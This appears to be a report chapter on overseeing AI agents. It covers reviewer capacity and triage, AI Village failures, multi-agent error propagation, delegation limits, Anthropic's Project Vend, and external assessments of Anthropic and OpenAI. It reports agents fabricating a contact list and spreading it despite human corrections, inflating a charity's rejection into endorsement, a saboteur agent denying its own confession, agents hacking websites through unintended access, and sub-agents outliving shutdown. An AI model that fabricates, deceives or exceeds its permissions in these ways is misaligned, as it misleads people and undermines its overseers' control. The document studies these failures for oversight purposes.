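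Users who stop approving each action may still be supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving steps beforehand to watching and stepping in. That works for a badly written function, but not for a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS.

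Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67 per cent) than on the simplest (87 per cent). These are rough estimates, because Claude itself classified each action in isolation.

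Businesses supervised their agents closely in 2025, according to *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 20 case studies and a survey of practitioners responsible for 86 deployed systems. Of those who answered each question, 68 per cent said their agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 per cent said they relied on people to check the output. Some teams had a model score its confidence in each answer, then sent experts the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest.

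The researchers recruited many of the respondents through their own networks, and agents have become far more capable since then. The number of steps shows how often an agent stopped for a person, but not how carefully that person looked.

### Twenty agents and one reviewer

Suppose a company runs 20 coding agents, each of which takes 45 actions an hour. If a person had to approve every action, the company would have 900 requests an hour. At one minute per request, approving them would take 15 people working without breaks. The agents would have to be very productive to justify that many reviewers.

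The company could instead use software to triage the actions and send only the riskiest 5 per cent to a person. That leaves 45 requests an hour, which one reviewer can handle in 45 minutes. Suppose that 9 of the 900 actions are harmful, that triage flags 90 per cent of those, and that the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the harmful actions they see. On average, the reviewer sees 8.1 harmful actions an hour and stops about 6.5. The other 2.5 go ahead, 0.9 because triage missed them and 1.6 because the reviewer approved them. Over an eight-hour day, about 20 harmful actions go ahead.

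These numbers are invented, and the 80 per cent may be too high. If the reviewer caught only 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, 7.9 of the 9 harmful actions each hour would go ahead. If 15 equally inattentive people checked all 900 actions, 7.8 would still go ahead. One alert reviewer with good triage would stop more harmful actions than all of them together.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. In the model, sending more actions to people for review makes the system less safe past a certain point. The result doesn't come from observing reviewers, so a company can't use it to find that point.

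### Measuring the reviewers

The easiest figure a company can collect to check how well its reviewers are doing is the override rate, which is the share of actions they reject or change. IMDA warns that a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but a low rate can also mean that there was little to reject. In the example, a perfect reviewer who saw all 900 actions would reject 1 per cent of them. A reviewer who saw only the 45 flagged actions and rejected 1 per cent would reject about one every two hours, while eight harmful ones arrived every hour. The company can't interpret the rate without some idea of how many harmful actions the reviewer sees.

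This also makes it risky to let software learn from past approvals. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They advise against treating repeated approval as a settled preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. They also want users to be able to reject a single action without rejecting the whole approach, a distinction that an override rate alone does not capture.

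Response time helps show whether a reviewer read a request, provided the company compares it with what the reviewer had to read. A reviewer can read a request to list some files in two seconds, but not a 30-line script.

A manager needs to watch both queue length and response times to see whether reviewers can keep up. If the company doubled its agents to 40 and kept the same triage, 90 requests would arrive every hour for a reviewer who can handle 60, and 240 would be waiting after eight hours. More likely, the reviewer would speed up, so response times would fall and the queue would stay short. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. IMDA says the system should refuse an action if it cannot reach a reviewer.

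Planting errors is the most direct test of reviewers, because the company knows the right answer. If it adds one harmless imitation of a dangerous action every hour, it will have 50 results in just over six working days. A reviewer who catches 40 of the 50 has an estimated catch rate of 80 per cent, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 per cent. The imitations have to resemble the agents' real mistakes and be few enough that reviewers don't become more alert than usual.

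Reid and colleagues also suggest working out the right decision in past cases, with plenty of time and resources, and comparing it with what reviewers catch under their normal load. If reviewers miss problems even when they have plenty of time, a lighter workload won't be enough, and they need training or better information. To keep reviewers' skills from fading, the company can have people make some decisions without the agent.

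### Which actions deserve a person

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions. Others consider approval at scale a formality and would rather limit what agents can reach, check actions automatically and make them reversible. For routine commands, the evidence favours the second view. Besides the experiment with testers, Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, though, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

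Automated checks that rely on a fixed list of dangerous commands can't take account of the circumstances. Tencent's *CodeBuddy Code v2.50.6 Release* reports that the company adjusted its list to stop blocking common commands, including one that forces a running program to quit. Forcing a program to quit is routine on a laptop, but at Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent that was about to shut down processes across a computing cluster, and blocked commands that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips.

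A model can take the circumstances into account, but it may be wrong about what the user agreed to. In an earlier test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the model missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

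Users know better than any model what they want and what they are willing to risk. Human approval is therefore most useful when the doubt is about either of those, and least useful when it is about what a line of code does. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. Willison, an independent software developer, wants more outside confirmation of Anthropic's results and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that they could misuse. The example above supports this preference, because if the company withdrew the permissions that made six of the nine harmful actions possible, the same triage and reviewer would let through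 about 0.8 harmful actions an hour instead of 2.5. The company could reverse some of the rest if somebody noticed in time, but it could not take back a password that an agent had published.

With such limits in place, people could concentrate on the few irreversible actions. If these made up 0.8 per cent of all actions, as in Anthropic's estimate, the 20 agents would produce about seven an hour, and a reviewer could spend eight minutes on each. The company would have to identify these actions beforehand, which is easier for a payment or a database deletion than for a script with an unexpected side effect. In CodeBuddy, the company could write an "ask" rule for each kind, which would apply even when a model handles the other approvals. It would also have to check developers' personal settings, because Tencent's documentation is inconsistent about whether a developer's own "allow" rule overrides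 an "ask" rule.

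## The AI Village: failures among agents run by one operator

A person who approves agents' actions one at a time can miss a failure that builds up between several agents, because each action may look reasonable by itself. A well-documented example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage. AI Digest gives agents from several AI companies a computer each, email, a lasting memory and a group chat, then sets them an open-ended goal. It chooses the models, writes their instructions, sets their hours and can remove any of them. Despite this control, four of the agents spent four days in 2025 looking for a contact list that one of them had invented.

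### The search for 93 contacts

In mid-2025 the agents were working two hours a day to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person, a goal they had largely chosen themselves. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's model o3 led the search for a venue, relying on a budget and a phone that did not exist. It later invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story's title.

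All four agents then tried to recover the missing names, and kept searching even though several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to "rebuild" the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk. Sonnet's version included three venues, and o3 eventually added some media outlets.

Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, puts the loss at more than eight hours per agent, which is consistent with four days of two-hour sessions. Across four agents, the total is at least 32 hours. The event still took place on 18 June, with 23 guests.

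AI Digest writes that the agents finally gave up and recognised that the list had never existed, but Reid and colleagues write that a person stepped in to end the search. AI Digest ran the experiment, so its account is probably more reliable.

### What AI Digest could have done

The Village comes close to single-organisation governance, although outside companies supplied the models and visitors could write in the chat. AI Digest could have deleted the empty file, corrected each agent's memory or paused o3. It had already ended the venue search by asking the agents to pick a park, and o3 immediately chose one. But AI Digest runs the Village to study how agents behave, so it had less reason than a business to interrupt them. The episode shows that a failure can start among agents that one operator controls, but it is weaker evidence of how hard it would be for a determined operator to stop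 one.

The people who corrected the agents had no more authority in the chat than other visitors. Some of those visitors asked for emails about budgies or encouraged the agents to look at pictures of cats, so an agent that obeyed everyone would have made other mistakes. A company could give the agents' accountable owner a separate channel and use software to copy the owner's corrections into every agent's instructions. This would make a correction harder to overlook, but the agents could still misread it.

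Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes what may be a separate incident, in which agents spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents took this as gaslighting. They treated the logs of their search as evidence that the document was real.

AI Digest eventually removed o3 because it had spread invented information for months. AI Digest's page on the agent, *o3*, gives its last day as 30 November 2025, more than five months after the event. Removing an agent stops it from making further false claims, but its earlier ones remain in the memories of any agents that saved them.

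Tekofsky calls the Village an "existence proof", not a controlled experiment. Each model ran as a single copy with its own accumulated memory, so a second run might have gone differently. Newer models behaved better. By the end of 2025, Tekofsky had not seen GPT-5.2 invent resources as o3 had. But in 2026, when the Village had grown to 27 agents, Kozobarich still found them treating agreement with one another as evidence.

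### Misread handoffs

Sonnet misread a handoff message from o3. The message referred to a list as if it existed, and Sonnet created an empty file instead of asking where the list was.

Researchers have found many such failures in experiments. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues had experts read transcripts of agents working together and label what went wrong. An early version of the study covered 150 tasks on five open-source frameworks for building groups of agents, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a later dataset of more than 1,600 transcripts from seven frameworks.

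The researchers sorted the failures into 14 types and three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in a version with more than 200 transcripts, about 42 per cent of failures came from how people had specified the system, 37 per cent from misalignment between agents and 21 per cent from poor checking of results. Misalignment between agents includes withholding information, drifting from the task and failing to ask for clarification.

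An operator can fix some failures in the first group by rewriting an ambiguous prompt or an unclear role. But Cemri and colleagues found that better role descriptions and coordination were not enough on their own. They didn't expect better models to solve everything either, and compared these systems to organisations of capable people that fail because they are badly structured. Their percentages come from research frameworks running older models and give only each cause's share of the failures, so a company can't use them to predict how often its own agents will fail.

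Structured handoffs, like the fixed form for the insurer's claims, prevent some misreadings. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a booking agent without such a form receives an accurate prose request for a contractor's flight to Sydney. The request omits the departure airport and class of travel, so the agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city.

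A form can still contain a false entry. If o3 had filled in a field for the number of contacts, it would presumably have entered 93. The operator would also need a field for the file's location, and software to check that the file existed and had 93 rows.

Some models also have trouble filling in the forms correctly. *MASLab* (2025) tested the framework AgentVerse with a small model on a set of maths problems and found that responses in the wrong format caused 57 per cent of the failures. Stronger models should do better, but the operator still has to decide what happens when a form arrives incomplete.

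### Errors that travel down a chain

Even when agents understand each other, small error rates compound. Suppose five agents process an invoice in turn. The first reads it, the second matches it to an order, the third checks the price, the fourth chooses an account and the fifth schedules the payment. If each agent is right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is about 77 per cent (0.95⁵). About 23 out of 100 invoices would contain at least one error, although every agent might have passed its own test. With ten steps, the share without an error falls to about 60 per cent.

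The result depends heavily on the assumption that the agents' errors are independent. If all five agents failed on the same five invoices, perhaps because the scans were illegible, the other 95 would go through correctly. The calculation also assumes that each agent's error rate stays the same whatever it receives, but an agent that starts from a wrong figure may make more errors.

Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a three-agent chain, in which the first agent planned the work, the second carried it out and the third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small share of earlier errors. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the later agents in a chain committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had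 supplied any substantial evidence.

An error can also grow as agents repeat it. Later in 2025, agents in the Village built an online tool to check whether people qualified for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International, the only one to reply, turned them down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents about the rejection but added that Heifer had "validated" the tool. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that the claim grew over dozens of emails, until Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus had received its own rejection from Heifer, and its memory contained both that rejection and Sonnet's claim, but it apparently never connected the two.

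For this project and another, the agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of them containing false statements. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails arrived. AI Digest then told the agents not to send unsolicited messages. It could have enforced this in software by letting the agents email only approved addresses.

The operator of the invoice system could put a check after each step. If the check caught four out of five errors and the agent then corrected them, each step would be right 99 per cent of the time, and about 95 per cent of invoices would be free of errors. Simple software can catch an impossible date or a price outside the usual range. Another model can look for less obvious problems, but both checks may miss a wrong figure that looks plausible. Comparing the final result with the original request helps when every agent has done its own job but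 the result is still wrong. Reid and colleagues also advise operators to ask whether they need agents at all, since a fixed sequence of model calls may be enough for work like invoices.

### Votes, shared blind spots and conformity

The operator could instead give three agents the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a claim is valid, and accept the majority answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* uses this kind of redundancy to make a system more reliable than its parts.

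Suppose each of three agents is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The majority vote is wrong if at least two of them are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7 per cent, because any of the three could be the one that is right. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 per cent, so the vote is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If the agents are always wrong together, however, the vote is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the same as a single agent.

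| How the three agents' errors are related | Share of votes that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8% |
| Half of each agent's errors shared by all three, the rest independent | 5.8% |
| All errors shared | 10% |

Real agents probably fall somewhere between the extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one of the leaderboards, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If each model had picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time.

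The 60 per cent figure can't go directly into the table because it doesn't measure how often two models fail on the same question. The figure matters most for questions with several possible answers, where two wrong agents outvote a right one only if they give the same wrong answer.

The usual remedy is to use models from different companies. This should help, because Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company tended to make similar errors. But they also found that errors were highly correlated among the larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. The agents that searched for the invented contact list came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all of them accepted it as real.

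They could also read one another's messages. Tekofsky attributes the spread of the belief to sycophantic agreement, with agents going along with what others said. Developers train language models to be agreeable to users, and the models seem to treat messages from other agents in much the same way. Reid and colleagues cite Weng and colleagues, who found substantial conformity in a range of leading models. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* includes a case in which an agent held a correct minority view but gave it up after the others criticised it.

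A discussion before the vote can therefore leave the operator with one opinion instead of three. To prevent this, the operator can collect each agent's answer before showing it the others. It can also instruct one agent to argue against the majority, or limit how much of the earlier discussion the agents see. Collecting answers separately removes the pressure to agree but leaves any blind spots from training. An agent told to dissent may talk the others out of a correct answer. Limiting what the agents see can remove a correction as easily as an error, just as OpenClaw lost Summer Yue's instruction to wait.

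### One person's data in another person's answer

Agents can also pass on true information to people who shouldn't have it. For example, a company's personnel agent might help one manager arrange an employee's medical leave. Another manager then asks who can work in June, and the agent replies that this employee will be recovering from surgery. The agent needed to know about the surgery for the first request, but the second manager was entitled to know only that the employee would be unavailable.

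Reid and colleagues trace this partly to training. Most models learn from conversations with a single user, so they cannot reliably track who may see which piece of text. Reid and colleagues cite tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues, published in 2024, in which models summarised meetings with several participants. The models leaked private information roughly 40 per cent of the time, even when explicitly told to protect it. Newer models may do better, but Yang and colleagues reported in 2026 that models still became much worse at withholding information over long conversations. A short test would therefore underestimate the problem.

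The safest remedy is to give the agent a fresh context for each person and task, with only the data it may pass on. For calculations, the operator can have the agent write a script instead of handling the data itself. A separate program then runs the script, tracks where each value came from and blocks any value about to reach the wrong recipient.

Separation works less well when the task requires combining people's data. An agent planning a team's holidays needs to know when everyone is away, so the operator might give it the dates but not the reasons. A filter on outgoing messages can catch an identity number, but it may miss a remark that someone is "recovering well".

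### Finding the cause with full access

After a failure, a sole operator can search every agent's records without asking another company for permission. It may still not find the cause.

Sometimes the record is incomplete. Agents in the Village stop after every 40 actions to decide what to add to their memory, and condense it when it gets too long. Kozobarich found that this process tends to keep conclusions but drop the doubts attached to them. AI Digest noticed that o3 often made up placeholder details, such as a name for a new account, and later treated them as real. Someone reading only o3's memory might therefore find an invented list recorded as fact.

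The operator can avoid this by keeping full logs outside the agents' memories. A record of what each agent inferred might have shown that Sonnet read "look up" as "create".

Full logs take a long time to review. In 520 hours of activity, o3 sent 7,357 messages and took 67,353 actions on its computer. A person who spent five seconds on each would need more than 100 hours to get through this one agent's log. Software can search and summarise the logs, but the summaries may be wrong. AI Digest used Claude to write its summary of o3's time in the Village, and warns readers that the summary might contain inaccuracies.

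A complete record may also fail to show which step was decisive. Anyone can read the Village's chat and the agents' memories and reasoning. o3 made the false claim, Sonnet created the file that appeared to support it, and the other agents treated the file as genuine. There would have been no search without the claim, but the log does not show whether, without the file, the search would have ended on the first day or gone on just as long.

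An operator could investigate a failure by restoring all the agents to an earlier checkpoint, changing one step and running them again. It would need to do this many times, because the same starting point can lead to different results. Even then, it might find several contributing causes. For this reason, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows a failure to have more than one label. As recently as September 2026, *DCFA* called the lack of understanding of why and how agent systems go off course a critical research gap.

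Agents are not reliable investigators of one another. In a game Kozobarich describes, some agents in the Village were secretly saboteurs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed its role in the public chat and then denied having done so. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, but other agents began to doubt the evidence. The agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for "amplifying unverified information".

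In other cases, no single step is decisive. When AI Digest gave the agents a tool for asking people to do physical tasks, Opus 4 proposed an artwork visible from space, and Gemini 2.5 reduced this to a scavenger hunt. The agents then praised and extended each other's ideas, and within five minutes the hunt included buried time capsules, environmental sensors and events across 24 time zones. The project failed because it had grown too large. Each addition made some sense given the one before, so it would be arbitrary to blame any single agent.

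Better logs won't help the operator find a cause that doesn't exist, but the operator can still decide beforehand who is accountable for the task as a whole. For the scavenger hunt, this would be whoever set such an open-ended goal without a budget or a size limit.

### Borrowed authority and agents left running

Delegation creates a different problem, because an agent can stay within its own limits while acting on a request that the sender had no authority to make. Suppose a manager allows a research agent to buy market reports costing up to $500. The research agent can't make payments, so it asks a finance agent that can pay invoices of up to $10,000. If it requests a $4,000 report, the finance agent can pay without exceeding its own limit, even though the manager never agreed to that price.

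Security specialists call the finance agent a confused deputy. Ordinary software can have the same weakness, but Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. In a variant, the research agent launches a new agent, rather than asking an existing one, and gives it permission to pay.

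The company can attach the manager's mandate to the request, stating that it covers market reports up to $500 and is valid until Friday. The payment system checks this mandate as well as the finance agent's general limit immediately before it pays. It checks again after any delay or failed attempt, in case the manager has withdrawn permission. A new agent can never receive more authority than the agent that launched it.

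This enforces only what the mandate specifies. The research agent could still spend $4,000 by buying eight reports at $500 each, unless the manager had also capped the total. Software can easily compare amounts and dates, but it may not be able to determine whether a $400 subscription counts as a market report.

Sub-agents can keep running after the agent that launched them has stopped. Suppose the research agent has launched ten sub-agents when its owner shuts it down. If the shutdown signal doesn't reach them, a one-hour time limit on each would still restrict them to at most ten more hours of work in total. The company can also cap how many sub-agents run at once and how much they may spend.

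A short time limit will interrupt some legitimate long jobs, and a sudden shutdown may leave a job half done. If a sub-agent has moved half of a customer database when the shutdown signal arrives, the company needs a way to finish or reverse the move. It also needs to cancel the sub-agents' access, in case one of them never receives the signal.

### An AI manager in Anthropic's shop

A company might try to solve these problems by having another agent supervise. Anthropic tried this in a small shop in its office, run with the testing company Andon Labs. In the first phase, a single Claude agent called Claudius managed the shop and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling metal cubes at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company gave Claudius newer models, better tools and an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash.

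Cash, the shop's chief executive, set sales targets and decided on requests for discounts and other favours. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which offset some of the savings from fewer discounts. Anthropic thought the shop might have become profitable in spite of Cash.

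Both agents used the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to agree. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Anthropic had more success giving Claudius procedures, such as researching the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but they were more realistic. A separate agent that designed and ordered branded goods also did fairly well, which Anthropic attributed partly to a clear division of work.

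The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools, prompts and staffing within the same period, and its employees gradually lost interest in tricking the agents. To measure the effect of the chief executive, Anthropic would have had to run similar shops with and without one.

The improvements also depended on who the customers were. When Anthropic let journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* test the setups from both phases, they persuaded the agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The research procedure was an instruction in a prompt, so a firm that expects such customers would do better to have software reject any sale below cost, even if the shopkeeper and its manager have agreed to it.

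### Testing the agents together

The company has to test the whole system, because a test of Claudius alone could not have shown that its manager would approve most of its requests. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents in an isolated environment and adding more as the evidence improves. Testers then introduce faults, such as a missing sub-agent, a late reply or two tools that give contradictory results, and check whether the system keeps the fault from spreading or makes it worse.

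To test for a repeat of the contact-list episode, the company could plant an empty file with a convincing name. It would count how many agents rely on the file after an hour, have the owner correct them, and count again an hour later. The second count matters because, as Reid and colleagues point out, existing tests of conformity measure how easily a model adopts a wrong answer, not how firmly it keeps it.

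Such tests take a lot of agent time. Four agents working for eight hours, as in the Village, use 32 agent-hours per run. After 60 independent runs without a failure, which would take 1,920 agent-hours, the company could be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate was below about 5 per cent. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of agents. Four agents form six pairs, while 27 form 351. Agents also adapt to one another and to their surroundings, so even a thorough test may not match what happens in use.

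The company should therefore include a single agent in the comparison. Tekofsky reports that in a few trials, one agent working alone on a goal from the Village was typically about as effective as the whole group. Using one agent would remove the handoffs, votes and delegation, along with the failures they cause. But it would also give that agent all the necessary permissions, which is why IMDA prefers several narrow agents. For a task that needs few permissions, such as planning a small event, a single agent seems better. A company that wants to keep payments separate from purchasing has a good reason to use two agents, even with the extra work of testing them together.

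## AI developers that run their own agents: outside checks on internal use

The AI Village ran on models that other companies had trained, whereas Anthropic uses its own model, Claude, on its own systems. Anthropic trains the model, writes its instructions, grants its permissions and can retrain it if it behaves badly. It also writes the public report on whether this use is safe. Hardly any other deployer can fix so much without outside help or withhold so much evidence of a problem. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company, but they kept considerable control over what those assessors can publish.

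### A model that nobody outside can use

Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), which summarises the company's August risk report. The risk report also revealed that Anthropic internally uses a model, called Model 2, that it does not plan to release. On a test of how well a model could stand in for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

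No customer or independent tester can use Anthropic's Model 2, so nobody outside the company has a record of a conversation with it, like the one Jake Moffatt could show a tribunal after using Air Canada's chatbot. Internal agents can still harm outsiders. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's business is evaluating models, so it benefits from that conclusion, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

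Anthropic deserves some credit for what it chose to reveal. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. It also admitted that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for a large set of conversations with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this lasted eleven months. Mowshowitz highlights Anthropic's admission that agents had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times during testing and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

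Readers know about these failures because Anthropic found them and chose to publish them, and they cannot tell what it missed or left out. Anthropic also decides what counts as alarming. Its *Risk Report* (2026) contains a revised threshold for the automation of AI research, and Mowshowitz finds the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. The report also includes a review of the misalignment argument by Claude, which is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, could have requested an outside review but had not. Anthropic itself arranged for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, to review parts of the report.

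### A figure just below two

Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about how much AI is speeding up AI research. If each model helps build the next one, outsiders have less time to notice a problem before a more capable model replaces the one they are studying. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold that depends on whether the pace of progress has doubled.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested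 that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

"Not yet 2" is a correct description of 1.97, but it left the public believing that the company was below the threshold when its own analysis could not establish that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, as Anthropic had claimed, but had plausibly already crossed the threshold. The two organisations therefore differed over how close the company was to a point at which its own policy calls for more caution, and only someone who had read both versions could have noticed.

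METR (2026) had found a different fault when it reviewed the section on automated research in the previous report, the February edition. The section relied partly on a staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low only because other evidence supported it, and would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

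For a second project, METR examined how much Anthropic's model development had sped up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, and that they held about fifteen interviews. They saw training data, headcounts and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for around 80 per cent of the speed-up.

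Outsiders can check part of this. On Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks, scores rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, so the benchmarks alone would leave a careful reader quite unsure. METR was more confident because it had also seen other evidence. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public has to take the stronger part of the argument on trust.

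The check was also slow. METR published its findings on 5 November, 113 days after the date the August report covers. If progress was twice as fast as before, Anthropic could have made as much progress in that time as it previously would have in more than seven months. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

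### What METR may see and publish

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR staff employee-like access. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, they can use internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic provides their computers and desks. This access is unusually wide, but during the study of acceleration Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to use the unreleased models.

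Under the new arrangement, Anthropic can no longer veto METR's risk analyses. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the earlier terms, which let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. The change still matters, because readers who know that a company can suppress unfavourable reviews have little reason to trust the favourable ones.

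Anthropic can still require redactions, and in the November assessment it could require them for any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, though some of the missing evidence was hard to describe without revealing it.

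A large redaction does not prove bad faith. After Anthropic's first exercise of this kind, METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance. In November, METR reported, without endorsing it, Anthropic's reason that it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason has some merit, since publishing methods for faster AI research would spread the acceleration that worries people. But the same reason would also cover almost anything a competitor might like to know. Someone with no stake in the competition would have to see the full text to tell dangerous details from merely valuable ones.

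### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at the company. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which has a defined task. METR, for example, will first look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

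Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* tells readers plainly that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The terms differ even between assessors at the same company:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What they can see | Nearly what the company's own risk team sees | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests |
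| What the company can have removed | Sensitive non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| A further limit | The company can decline requests for data | What staff say needs the company's confirmation or independent proof | No publication of results about internal-only models |

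The last limit on Transluce prevents it from publishing findings about internal models, which outsiders have no other way to learn about. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its users more often than the released version, it could publish only the result for the released version. The complete findings still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is an advantage because the committee oversees the company and Transluce can take disputes to it directly.

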